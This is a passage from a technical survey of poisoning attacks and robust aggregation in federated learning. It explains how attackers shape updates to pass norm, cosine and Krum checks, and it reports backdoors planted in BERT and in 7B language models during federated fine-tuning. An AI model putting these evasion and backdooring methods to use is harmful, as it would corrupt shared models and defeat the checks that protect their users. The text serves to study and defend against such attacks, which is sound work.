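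CAF's test results are better than these limits might suggest. Allouah and colleagues trained a network with 431,080 parameters on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 10 honest participants, up to 5 attackers and added privacy noise. When attackers trained on falsified labels, CAF reached about 90% accuracy on both datasets, almost the same as training without attackers. The best of the median, trimmed mean and geometric median barely passed 50%. Multi-Krum matched CAF in one of the four main comparisons and fell behind in the other three.

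With ten benign updates, the better bound could account for at most a threefold difference in bias. The worst case over all attacks poorly predicts what a particular attack does. Attackers who train on false labels tend to push in a shared direction, which spectral filtering is designed to find.

### Operator-norm robustness

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, connect these one-round bounds to the result of a whole training run. They treat the server's combined update as a gradient with a limited error, which lets them reuse existing theory about training with inaccurate gradients. In the usual definition, a rule is robust with coefficient $\nu$ if

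$$\text{bias}^2 \le \nu \times \text{mean squared distance of benign updates from their mean}.$$

This mean squared distance equals the trace of their covariance matrix. Gaucher and colleagues also define a stricter version that replaces the trace with the matrix's operator norm, $\lambda_{\max}$. CAF satisfies this version.

For 100 participants, 10 attackers, a million parameters and independent noise, the published coefficients give these guarantees:

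| Rule | Measure of benign spread | Upper bound on the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | Mean squared distance | $2{,}240\sigma$ |
| Huber estimator | Mean squared distance | $530\sigma$ |
| CAF | Largest variance | $98\sigma$ |

The Huber estimator in the table is a new rule from Gaucher and colleagues. It starts from a guess at the mean and repeatedly computes each update's deviation from the guess, shortens the largest deviations to a common length, and moves the guess by the average deviation. Its coefficient, $2f/(n-3f)$, is close to the best possible one, $f/(n-2f)$. Krum's coefficient is at least 6, even with no attackers, because Krum returns a single noisy update.

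These figures are guarantees, and the real bias can be far smaller. Balancing the forces on the geometric median gave a bias of $112\sigma$ under the same conditions, a twentieth of its bound. Gaucher and colleagues write that the operator-norm version can improve on the usual one by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$ when benign variation is nearly equal in all directions. The sample variance of 90 updates can't be nearly equal in a million directions, and in the table CAF improves on the Huber estimator by a factor of about 5.

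CAF's limit of $98\sigma$ is close to the ordinary sampling error in a single round, since the average of 90 benign updates is about $105\sigma$ from the true mean. But attackers can push in the same direction every round, so their bias can accumulate faster than sampling error, which points in a new random direction each time. Over 100 rounds, the random errors would add up to a length of about $1{,}050\sigma$, while a constant bias of $98\sigma$ per round would add up to $9{,}800\sigma$.

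These bounds all scale with the benign spread, so reducing the spread helps every rule. In the system of Allouah and colleagues, participants send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, instead of the latest gradient. If each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 and the noise is independent from round to round, the standard deviation eventually falls to 23% of its original value, which reduces how far attackers can move the average.

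Momentum does not remove the differences that come from participants' data. Gaucher and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, under every possible rule, some error remains however long training lasts if honest participants have different data. This error grows with those differences and with the ratio $f/(n-2f)$, or faster if the participants' gradients diverge further as the shared gradient grows. The bound comes from examples with a single parameter, so it doesn't prove that an error growing with $d$ is unavoidable. Gaucher and colleagues also assume convex losses in their theory, which neural networks don't have. The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues also covers non-convex losses, but for those it limits only the size of the gradient, not the loss.

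### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, which makes spectral filtering fast enough for large models without working in blocks. RandEigen first multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which shortens it to about $100 \ln d$ coordinates while roughly preserving distances. For a million parameters, this leaves about 1,400 coordinates. The server then finds the direction in which these short vectors vary most and removes the full updates whose short versions lie far out along it. RandEigen needs no threshold based on clean data. It stops when the variance in the leading direction no longer changes from one pass to the next, after $2n\varepsilon$ passes, or when fewer than a share $1 - 5\varepsilon$ of the updates remain.

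RandEigen's running time grows almost in proportion to $nd$, the amount of data received. In the image experiments, it took 2 to 3 seconds per round, compared with 32 to 42 seconds for two earlier filters that worked in blocks of 1,000 coordinates. Lee and colleagues call it the first strong rule with a running time nearly proportional to $nd$. In the same year, Allouah and colleagues described a fast variant of CAF whose running time is also nearly proportional to $d$ but has an extra factor of $f$.

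RandEigen's proven bias bound is much looser than the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the theory. In expectation, the bias is at most

$$\sqrt{20}\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon} + 2\right)\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}} .$$

The multiplier is 116 when one participant in twelve is hostile, the largest share the proof covers. It rises as attackers become rarer, reaching about 900 when 1% of participants are hostile, which is more than $\sqrt d$ for the image networks in the paper's tests. The increase comes from the method of proof, since fewer attackers should not be able to do more harm.

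The theorem also assumes that the benign updates are "stable", meaning that leaving out a limited share of them changes their mean and variance only a little. With the constants in the paper, every set of vectors meets this condition, because the permitted change is a multiple of the set's measured spread. The theorem therefore holds for any number of parameters, but only because $\lambda_{\max}$ includes all the growth with dimension.

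The experiments are more encouraging. Lee and colleagues report that RandEigen neutralized ten poisoning attacks, including ones that lower overall accuracy, target single classes or plant backdoors. In the main tests, 20% of participants were hostile. On MNIST, an attack designed against two earlier spectral filters reduced accuracy to about 10% with either filter, but accuracy stayed at 93.4% with RandEigen. In BERT, a language model with roughly 134 million parameters, a backdoor that always worked without a defence worked 6.6% of the time with RandEigen. When there was no attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by at most 2%. It remained effective with up to 33% hostile participants, but beyond that either accuracy fell or the targeted attacks worked as well as with no defence.

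The theorem can't explain this success, because the experiments had far fewer updates than parameters and a larger hostile share than the proof covers. The image networks had about 262,000 parameters and 100 participants, and BERT had only 20 participants. RandEigen more likely succeeded because the poisoned updates were easy to see. In the paper's plots, they lie far outside the benign ones along the leading directions. The attack on earlier filters exploited their fixed threshold, which RandEigen doesn't have, so that attack's failure is weak evidence of how RandEigen would perform against attackers who plan for its stopping rule.

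Lee and colleagues caution that a small bias "does not imply a complete defense against all possible poisoning attacks", because an attacker might move each update very little and still reach their goal over many rounds. This caveat applies to every bound on bias. The harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier moved the model by only 0.071. A bias of 0.001 per round, always in the same direction, would cover that distance in 71 rounds if the benign updates did nothing to reverse it.

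## Attack experiments: what got past the scores and what harm followed

An attack experiment measures whether the server's rule accepted the poisoned updates and, separately, how much worse the shared model became. A poisoned update can pass the check without doing harm, and a model can perform badly under a defence that was already failing without any attack.

### The most direct test

Wang and colleagues followed their existence theorem with an attack called Faker. It searches for a model whose parameters differ as much as possible from those of an honest model while keeping an acceptable score under the defence.

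In the main experiments, 100 participants trained small networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Twenty were attackers who worked independently. Each knew which defence the server used and had their own honestly trained model, but could not see other participants' models.

The six defences included Krum, FLTrust and FLAME. This version of norm clipping rejected any model whose length fell outside a fixed range. DiverseFL compared each model's direction and length with those of a model trained on clean data, and ShieldFL used only cosine similarity. The next table shows the share of test images that the shared model misclassified when every participant had images from all ten classes. Random guessing would misclassify a share of 0.90.

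| Defence | MNIST, without → with attack | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 → 0.18 | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.49 → 0.64 |
| Norm clipping | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.40 → 0.55 |
| FLTrust | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.15 → 0.23 | 0.41 → 0.77 |
| FLAME | 0.07 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.77 | 0.46 → 0.48 |
| DiverseFL | 0.06 → 0.56 | 0.18 → 0.40 | 0.48 → 0.65 |
| ShieldFL | 0.07 → 0.90 | 0.15 → 0.90 | 0.48 → 0.68 |

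The harm ranged from almost nothing to a useless model, and the same defence could do well on one dataset and badly on another. The paper gives one number per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

Two older poisoning attacks generally did much less damage than Faker. They raised FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 to about 0.75, nearly as high as Faker did, but added at most 0.03 to the error in every other setting in the table. Designing the poisoned model around the defence's score therefore increased the damage substantially.

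### What acceptance meant

Wang and colleagues report that Faker's success rate at passing the defences was 100% on all three datasets. They measured it over 100 rounds with 20 attackers, and with images from only five classes per participant. The definition of success depended on the defence:

- For FLTrust and FLAME, the server had to accept every poisoned model in the round.
- For norm clipping and DiverseFL, it had to discard none of them.
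- For Krum, it had to select a poisoned model as the round's result.
- For ShieldFL, it had to give the poisoned model a higher weight.

Krum's result is the most informative because Krum keeps only one model. It selected a poisoned model in at most 9% of rounds under the two older attacks and in every round under Faker. Its error rose from 0.48 to 0.66 on MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST.

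Acceptance by FLTrust is much weaker evidence that an attack did harm. The older attacks also passed in every round, yet the error on MNIST was 0.08 and 0.06, no higher than the 0.09 without an attack. FLTrust accepts anything with a positive cosine, and Faker multiplies parameters only by positive factors. If each parameter $w_j$ is multiplied by $\alpha_j > 0$, the dot product of the old and new models is $\sum_j \alpha_j w_j^2$, which is always positive, so the new model's cosine to the original is positive too.

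The server compares the submitted model with its own, which is normally very similar too. According to the paper, the defences scored whole local models, not the changes made in training. Whole models that start from the same parameters have a cosine similarity close to 1 even if they changed in opposite directions. Cao and colleagues' original FLTrust compares the changes, so an update that reversed honest training would have a negative cosine and get no weight. The experiment doesn't show whether Faker would get past that comparison.

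Scoring whole models also weakens norm clipping. In the earlier example, the shared model has length 100 and honest changes have length 1. A limit of 101 on the length of the whole model would allow a change of length 14 at right angles to the shared model, since $\sqrt{101^2 - 100^2} \approx 14.2$. Krum is unaffected because it uses distances between participants' models, and the shared starting point cancels out when one model is subtracted from another.

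The same problem makes another test against FoolsGold hard to interpret. Faker's version of an attack using many identities raised the error from 0.10 to 0.63 on MNIST and from 0.52 to 0.90 on CIFAR-10. FoolsGold penalizes participants who resemble each other, but if the server compared whole models, the honest participants would also have looked nearly identical.

### Results that are hard to attribute to the attack

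Some defences failed even without an attack. When each participant had images from only two classes, Krum's error on MNIST was already 0.89, and the attack raised it to 0.90. ShieldFL's error on Fashion-MNIST was 0.90 with or without an attack. The attack did do harm under other defences in the same test, raising error from 0.17 to 0.80 with norm clipping on MNIST and from 0.19 to 0.90 with FLAME on Fashion-MNIST.

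More uneven data did not always lead to more harm. With 20 attackers, FLTrust's error on MNIST was 0.12 when participants had all ten classes, 0.90 when they had five and 0.34 when they had two. Wang and colleagues don't explain this pattern. They report results for plain averaging only when there was no attack, so their results don't show how much damage each defence prevented.

The harm depended heavily on the number of attackers. With five classes per participant, a single attacker among 100 raised the error by at most 0.10 under five of the defences. Under ShieldFL, one attacker made the model no better than guessing. Ten attackers raised the model's error under FLTrust on MNIST from 0.09 to 0.90.

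The figures for 50 attackers are inconsistent. In one table, FLTrust's error on MNIST falls from 0.90 with 20 attackers to 0.11 with 50, while another table lists 0.90 for both. A copying error is more likely than a defence that improves with more attackers, so these figures are poor evidence for or against the defence.

Attacking in only one round, late in training, usually did less harm. On MNIST, the error rose by at most 0.05, except under ShieldFL, where it rose from 0.09 to 0.78. On CIFAR-10, one poisoned round raised FLAME's error from 0.58 to 0.80.

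### Whether high dimension was the cause

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness mainly to the models' high dimension, since one score mixes the effects of all the parameters, so they propose scoring randomly chosen parameters instead. Their experiments support the claim that the scores miss some harmful changes, but not the explanation that high dimension is the main cause.

ShieldFL, the defence that did worst, failed because cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, and the attackers sent models whose vectors were far too long. This failure doesn't depend on dimension. It happens even in a model with one parameter, as in the earlier example where an update of −100 had a perfect cosine similarity to a benign update of −1.

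In the main experiments, the attackers also needed only two adjustable factors, each applied to a whole block of the network. When Wang and colleagues repeated the test with one factor for every parameter, the error changed by at most 0.03 across 18 combinations of defence and dataset.

This comparison is limited because two factors had already raised the error to 0.90 in half of the combinations, leaving little room for more harm. The method also optimizes only one factor and picks the others from a permitted range, so it makes little use of the extra freedom. High dimension wasn't necessary for the attack, but a better optimizer might have benefited from it.

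The worst results came from some of the harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, one attacker among five participants raised the error from 0.58–0.68 to 0.99 under all six defences. That test used a deeper network, ResNet-18, but the task, the data and the number of participants changed too. Isolating the effect of dimension would require changing only the number of parameters.

### Backdoors and small shifts in 2018 and 2019

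Earlier experiments had already found two ways to evade the scores. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted backdoors in an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and a word predictor with 10 million. One hostile participant in one round was enough to raise the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs. The success rate declined as training with honest participants continued, though some backdoors lasted much longer than others.

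The attacker made its update much longer than an honest one so that it would survive averaging, but this didn't change the update's direction. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that honest updates were almost at right angles to each other, and the cosines between them had a variance of only $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$. A backdoored update at right angles to the rest therefore looked normal when the server compared the directions of each pair of updates.

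High dimension seems to have contributed here. The cosine between random vectors with 2.7 million coordinates would have a variance of $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The paper doesn't specify which network it measured, but if it was the image classifier, the honest updates were about as close to right angles as random vectors would be. When almost every pair of updates has a cosine near zero, that value can't be used to tell where an update came from.

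The cosine between a submitted whole model and the current shared model was more useful because it depends on the length of the change, so it could expose the lengthened update. Attackers could avoid this by including the score in their training objective, and they still achieved high backdoor accuracy. Clipping also had some effect. In a test with a bound of 15, the updates for five of ten backdoor sentences exceeded the limit. But bounds tight enough to stop the backdoors altogether also made the word predictor much worse at its ordinary task.

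Five attackers among 100 participants could also reach 50% backdoor accuracy together while each sent an update of ordinary length.

In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) made small shifts in many coordinates, which Bulyan's coordinate-by-coordinate check still allows. They reused the two network designs from El Mhamdi and colleagues, with about 80,000 and a million parameters. All participants drew their data from the same distribution. Each poisoned value stayed roughly within the normal spread of honest values for that coordinate.

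Although each such shift is small, shifts of one standard deviation $\sigma$ across a million coordinates add up to a Euclidean distance of $1{,}000\sigma$. Krum scores updates by this distance, so an attacker can put all of it into one coordinate, and the poisoned update will still be as close to the honest ones as they are to each other.

On CIFAR-10, with 20% of participants hostile and shifts of $1\sigma$, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under a trimmed mean. These falls are relative to the 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell by only 28% under plain averaging, because averaging diluted the shift with the honest majority's values, while Krum used the poisoned update undiluted. Even with 5% of participants hostile, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

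The MNIST test used larger shifts, of $1.5\sigma$, and 12 hostile participants out of 51. Krum still chose the poisoned update, although the earlier formula for identical attackers limits the shift to $\sqrt{48/26}\,\sigma \approx 1.36\sigma$ per coordinate here. That formula assumes equal, independent noise, and real updates apparently let attackers make larger shifts than it predicts.

Backdoors needed even smaller shifts. Baruch and colleagues trained the network to give a chosen label to any image with a bright square in one corner, and kept every coordinate within $0.2\sigma$ of the mean. The table shows the share of marked images given the attacker's label, then the accuracy on ordinary images.

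| Aggregation rule | Backdoor, MNIST | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

Here too, the defences did worse than plain averaging. Krum tends to select updates near the centre, and an update within $0.2\sigma$ of the mean in every coordinate is much closer to the centre than any honest update. With larger shifts on MNIST, however, plain averaging did worse than the defences, and the backdoor worked every time.

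### Language models

Attack experiments have since moved to the fine-tuning of language models. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) reported that participants who trained on harmful data could weaken a language model's safety, and that the server could hardly tell them from honest participants by comparing models. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025) argues that billions of parameters give attackers more room to hide harmful behaviour and make statistical detection harder. Experiments from 2026 can partly test that argument.

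Cai and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They had five honest and two hostile participants fine-tune DistilBERT (67 million parameters), Pythia (160 million) and Qwen2.5 (500 million) to sort texts by topic. The attackers could observe some of the honest updates and kept their own updates' distances and cosine similarities close to those of the honest ones. On news articles, the shared model's accuracy fell by about 10% for DistilBERT, 26% for Pythia and 5.8% for Qwen2.5. On a set of questions and answers, it fell by 8.1%, 13% and 11%, respectively.

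The manipulated Qwen2.5 model also gave fluent explanations for its wrong answers. For example, it labelled a story about petrol prices and Walmart's sales as world news and justified the label by citing the company's global business.

In plots of both scores, the poisoned updates overlapped with the honest ones throughout training. The evaluation doesn't report how many poisoned updates a filter rejected, so it doesn't show how a particular threshold would have performed.

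The 2019 attack did badly in the same test. Its updates were much closer to the combined update, and much more similar to the other updates, than honest ones were. A server that flagged updates for being too close or too similar would have found them. The attack also did less harm to the larger models.

Cai and colleagues then varied how many parameters participants trained. The rank of the LoRA matrices sets this number. The largest setting trained all the parameters, except for Qwen2.5, where it trained 34.6 million. The table gives accuracy on the question-and-answer set.

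| Model | No attack, rank 8 | Attack, rank 8 | Attack, rank 32 | Attack, rank 128 | Attack, largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.9% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 61.2% | 52.6% |
| Pythia | 64.0% | 49.1% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.2% |

Training more parameters did not always seem to help the attacker. From left to right in the table, accuracy roughly fell for DistilBERT, rose for Qwen2.5, and fell and then rose for Pythia. The comparison is imperfect because the paper gives accuracy without an attack only for rank 8, and training more parameters can also change how well honest fine-tuning works. Raising the rank also doesn't lengthen the vector that the server scores, because the product of the two LoRA matrices has the same number of entries at every rank.

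### When the server scores the wrong thing

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, attacked systems that check and average the two LoRA matrices separately, although only their product changes the model. This weakness does not depend on dimension and exists even if each matrix has a single entry. For example, the pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have factors of the same length, but their products are 1 and −1.

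When two of ten participants were hostile, a limit on norms detected none of their updates, and FoolsGold detected 1.2%. A test for unusual directions of variation, related to spectral filtering, also detected none and wrongly flagged 13.65% of honest updates.

The attack did the most harm to ChatGLM-6B, raising its perplexity from 21.3 to 70.1 and its grammar errors from 3.9 to 13.3 on the paper's measure. LLaMA-33B's perplexity doubled, but its BLEU score, which measures how much its answers overlap with reference answers, did not change. For LLaMA-13B, BLEU falls from 0.83 to 0.71 in the paper's text but rises from 0.77 to 0.83 in its table.

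Openly malicious answers became more common in all five models but remained a small share of the total. They rose from 1.4% to 6.6% in LLaMA-7B and from 0.3% to 5.6% in ChatGLM-6B. The paper's headline increase of 833% refers to one group of topics in LLaMA-7B, where corrupted answers rose from 0.81% to 7.56%.

Dong and colleagues suggest that servers also check the product of the matrices, which takes some extra computation. This would catch updates whose matrices have normal scores separately but not when multiplied. It would still miss Cai and colleagues' attack, which had normal scores even on the product.

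### Backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, tested five kinds of backdoor on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ten participants, up to four of them hostile, trained LoRA matrices with about 16.8 million parameters in total. In one set of tests, the backdoors were meant to make the model express negative sentiment when a trigger appeared. Across the five kinds, they worked on LLaMA2 an average of 68% of the time when updates were combined by plain averaging and 74% with the FLAME defense. FLAME lowered the average rate only from 34% to 32% on Qwen2.5 and from 24% to 17% on Mistral.

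Another set was meant to make the models answer harmful requests. With plain averaging, LLaMA2 did so in 43% to 57% of cases with the trigger, but also in 40% to 47% without it. That looks more like a general loss of safety than a hidden backdoor, and testing the model's ordinary behaviour could reveal it.

Cosine similarity could still reveal the attackers, because their shared goal made their updates more similar to each other than honest updates were. FedGraph, the defence Chen and colleagues propose, links participants whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and looks for unusual positions in the resulting network. It reduced the success rate of the negative-sentiment backdoors to at most 3.5% on all three models.

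Cosine similarity alone therefore doesn't explain FLAME's failure. One possible reason is that FLAME's published algorithm compares whole models, while FedGraph compares the changes. Also, unlike the attackers in Cai and colleagues' experiments, those in this test didn't try to hide their agreement.

Krum, which uses only distances, withstood the attack in another experiment of this size. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied ten honest participants who unknowingly trained on poisoned examples. When 10% of all training data was poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time in Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. With only 2% poisoned, it still worked more than 70% of the time.

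When fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data, Krum kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1% to 2%. Without a defence, the backdoor's success rate exceeded 60% when four of the ten participants had poisoned data. Krum failed once most participants had poisoned data, because its assumptions no longer hold at that point, whatever the model's size.

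Nobody in this experiment shaped an update to fit a score, which made Krum's task easier. The timing of checks also mattered. Zhao and colleagues found that the backdoor's share of the combined update rose quickly, peaked and then faded. Once the model had learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produced almost no further change, and updates from affected participants began to resemble clean ones. A server that started checking only then would find little to detect, even though the backdoor was already in the model.

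## Measurements of real updates and realistic settings

The Gaussian calculations assume that benign updates differ only by independent noise of equal size in every coordinate. Real updates come from people with different handwriting, vocabularies and amounts of data. Measurements suggest that the assumption describes the directions of benign updates fairly well but their lengths poorly.

### Norms and cosines of honest updates

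*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* reports experiments on four tasks: classifying photographs, recognising handwritten characters, predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays and predicting the next word in posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. In the last three, each participant's data came from one real writer, dramatic role or forum user. The networks had between about 820,000 and 11 million parameters. In each round, 50 participants trained, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all 1,225 pairs of updates.

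On all four tasks, this average fell close to zero after a few rounds. It stayed clearly higher when each participant took only one training step per round.

The length of the combined update gives a second check. If $n$ updates of length $\ell$ have an average cosine of $c$, their mean has squared length

$$\ell^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)c\right).$$

With $c = 0$, the length of the combined update falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and this rule closely predicted the lengths measured on Stack Overflow after the first rounds. If $c$ were even 0.01, the rule would fail, because going from 50 participants to 200 would shorten the combined update by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2.

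Large positive and negative cosines can cancel to give an average near zero, so the spread of the cosines matters too. For independent updates with no common part, the variance of the cosine is about $1/r$, where $r$ is the effective dimension. The variance that Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured corresponds to an $r$ of about 2.8 million, so their honest updates spread over millions of directions.

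Honest updates can vary in length far more than the Gaussian model predicts. In that model, with a million parameters, lengths differ by less than 0.1%. In the handwriting task, some honest updates were long enough to wreck the shared model. The researchers had tuned the learning rates for 10 participants per round and then raised the number. No run failed with 10 participants, but with 800, four out of five runs lost at least half their training accuracy in a single round, and the length of the combined update spiked each time.

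All the participants in those runs were honest. The paper's explanation is that the shared model sometimes fits one person's data so badly that their gradient becomes enormous, and a larger group is more likely to include such a person. If 800 updates of length $\ell$ are at right angles to each other, their average has a length of only $0.035\ell$, so a single update about 28 times as long as the others would contribute as much as all of them together.

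Clipping ended the failures. The server kept adjusting a length limit so that about 80% of updates fell below it, and shortened the rest to the limit. This altered about one in five honest updates every round, and the model still trained normally.

### How differing data loosen the threshold

Suppose each benign update is the sum of a common mean, a shift that reflects the participant's own data, and independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. If the shift has length $b$, the squared distance from the mean averages $d\sigma^2 + b^2$. With a million parameters and $b = 500\sigma$, the distance is about $1{,}118\sigma$. Participants without a shift lie at about $1{,}000\sigma$, with a standard deviation of about $0.7\sigma$, so the honest participant with the shift is about 167 standard deviations farther from the mean than they are.

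To keep this participant, the server has to raise its threshold to about $1{,}120\sigma$. It then also accepts an attacker's update that adds a shift of $500\sigma$, in any direction, to ordinary noise. If all participants had identical data, the attacker could hide a shift of only about $37.6\sigma$.

Honest updates do not always shrink as the model converges, although Che and colleagues assumed they do in their account of late training. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) reports a test with two honest participants who trained on handwritten digits for 1,000 rounds. When one held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9, both the combined update and the longer of the two individual updates shrank. When the participants' labels conflicted, the combined update still shrank to zero, but the longer individual update stopped shrinking and even grew. The shared model had settled on a compromise,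 but each participant's training still moved away from it. A server that tightened its length limit as the combined update shrank would eventually reject both participants' updates.

Krum performs poorly when data is divided unevenly among participants. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) divided the CIFAR-10 photographs so that two random images from one participant would show the same class about 55% of the time, against 10% under an even split. Averaged over their attacks, Krum's accuracy was 26% to 28%, lower than the coordinate-wise median's. They explain that honest updates form several groups when data is this uneven, and Krum may jump between the groups or choose an attacker's update in the middle.

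Instead of loosening the threshold, a defense can make honest updates more alike. Zhang and colleagues do this in FL-OA by adding a correction term to each participant's training, which keeps local models from drifting apart. The method relies on participants to apply the correction, and attackers can ignore it.

### One trade between false alarms and missed attacks

Measured update lengths give a rough numerical basis for choosing a threshold. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) trained a small digit classifier on images from 3,383 writers, with 30 participants per round. In most rounds, 90% of the benign updates were shorter than 2. One attacker took part in every round and tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s.

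The attacker knew the server's limit on length and never exceeded it, so a length check could not detect the attack. The limit only restricted how far the attacker could move the average. With 30 participants, an update of length 3 moves it by at most 0.1.

Sun and colleagues give only one percentile of the benign lengths, so we assume that the median is 1.2 and that the logarithm of the length is Gaussian. The third column of the table doubles the standard deviation of that logarithm to imitate participants whose data differ more.

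| Limit on length | Honest updates over the limit | Same, with twice the spread | Most the attacker can move the average | Backdoor in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 26% | 0.07 | not tested |
| 3 | 1.1% | 13% | 0.10 | stopped |
| 5 | 0.02% | 3.7% | 0.17 | not stopped |

A limit of 3 works well in the original setting. It affects about 1.1% of honest updates, or one every three rounds, and Sun and colleagues found almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. With twice the spread, the same limit affects nearly four of the 30 participants in every round. The server would have to raise the limit to 7.5 to get back to 1.1%, and a limit of 5 already failed to stop the backdoor.

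The harm from a false alarm depends on what the server does next. If it rejects an honest update of length 4, it loses everything that participant contributed, but if it clips the update to length 3, it keeps the direction and three quarters of the length. Tight limits therefore do much less harm with clipping, although if the same people send long updates every round, their data will count for less in the final model.

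### How many directions honest updates use

The cosine measurements point to a very high effective dimension, but research on the curvature of the loss seems to point to a very low one. The loss of a trained network is nearly flat in most directions and curves steeply in a few "sharp" ones. The sharp directions are the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

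Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, trained three networks to sort images into ten classes. The smallest had about 90,000 parameters. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient's squared length lay in the ten sharpest directions. The space spanned by those directions stayed roughly the same for hundreds of steps.

If benign updates varied in only ten directions, squared distances would vary by at least 45% and would hardly concentrate. But Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient over the whole training set, which reflects what participants have in common more than how they differ. They also measured single gradients, whereas a participant's update normally adds up many steps.

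Because of the second difference, the total update can point in a very different direction from the individual gradients. For example, the loss $\tfrac12(100x^2 + y^2)$ of a two-parameter model is sharp along $x$ and flat along $y$. At $x = 0.05$ and $y = 1$, the gradient is $(5, 1)$, so 96% of its squared length lies along $x$. A gradient descent step with learning rate 0.02 moves $x$ to −0.05 and $y$ to 0.98, and the next step moves $x$ back to 0.05. After 50 steps, $x$ is where it started and $y$ has fallen to 0.36. Every gradient along the way had a large sharp component, but the total update lies entirely along the flat direction.

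Later experiments found something similar in real networks. According to *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026), Song and colleagues (2024) overturned the claim that learning happens in the tiny subspace of sharp directions. Steps restricted to the sharp directions did not reduce the loss, while steps restricted to all the other directions did. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports the same result, but adds that training from the start without the sharp directions often became unstable at high learning rates. In *BSFA* (2025), changing the step size in the sharp directions mainly affected stability, while changing it in the flat directions mainly affected training speed.

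Deng and colleagues explain the paradox for losses that are exactly quadratic, like the one in the example. When the sharp directions are much steeper than the rest, then over a range of step sizes the sharp part of a step raises the loss and the flat part lowers it.

*Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) directly examined how participants' updates differ from each other, which the results above do not cover. Four workers trained copies of a small network for five steps, averaged them and repeated. This procedure is the same as federated averaging. The researchers collected the differences between each worker's model and the average. The space spanned by a few dozen recent differences contained a substantial part of the gradient's sharp component, and including more differences captured more of it. They tested three small networks,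 two for images and one for film reviews.

In their theory, disagreement along a direction grows with the gradient noise there, and this noise grows with curvature $\lambda$ roughly as $\lambda^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. The effective dimension depends strongly on $\gamma$. Suppose ten directions have curvature 100 and a million have curvature 1, and ignore how repeated steps damp or amplify the noise. The effective dimension is then about 911,000 with $\gamma = 1$ and about 1,200 with $\gamma = 2$, although the ten sharp directions still account for only 9% of the squared length in the second case. The typical variation in distance rises from 0.07% to 2%.

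A distance threshold has to be looser for every client because the updates spread out along ten directions. If the server could identify those directions, it could remove them before measuring distance, and the updates would cluster tightly again. It would still have to check the removed directions separately, since an attacker could hide a change there.

Dimlioglu and colleagues measured how well the disagreements cover the sharp directions, but not what share of the disagreement lies in them, so their results don't settle which case is closer to the truth. Their workers also had evenly divided data, and participants with different data could disagree along other directions as well.

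*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) reports that restricting training to about 750 or 1,000 carefully chosen directions did not significantly harm the network's final test loss. This is evidence that a network can learn within a small space, but ordinary participants' updates may still vary across a much larger one.

For language models, LoRA can limit the effective dimension. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero and the same random $A$ for all participants. While $A$ has hardly changed, every participant's change to the layer is some $B$ times the same $A$. In the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 rows and columns and matrices of rank 8, the changes then vary in at most 32,768 directions. Squared distances would vary by at least 0.8% for that layer, compared with 0.03% if all 16.8 million entries varied independently. The limit on the effective dimension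 rises as the participants' copies of $A$ grow different from one another.

### Equal functions, distant parameters

Even a perfect measurement of distance would be an indirect measure of what an update does. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

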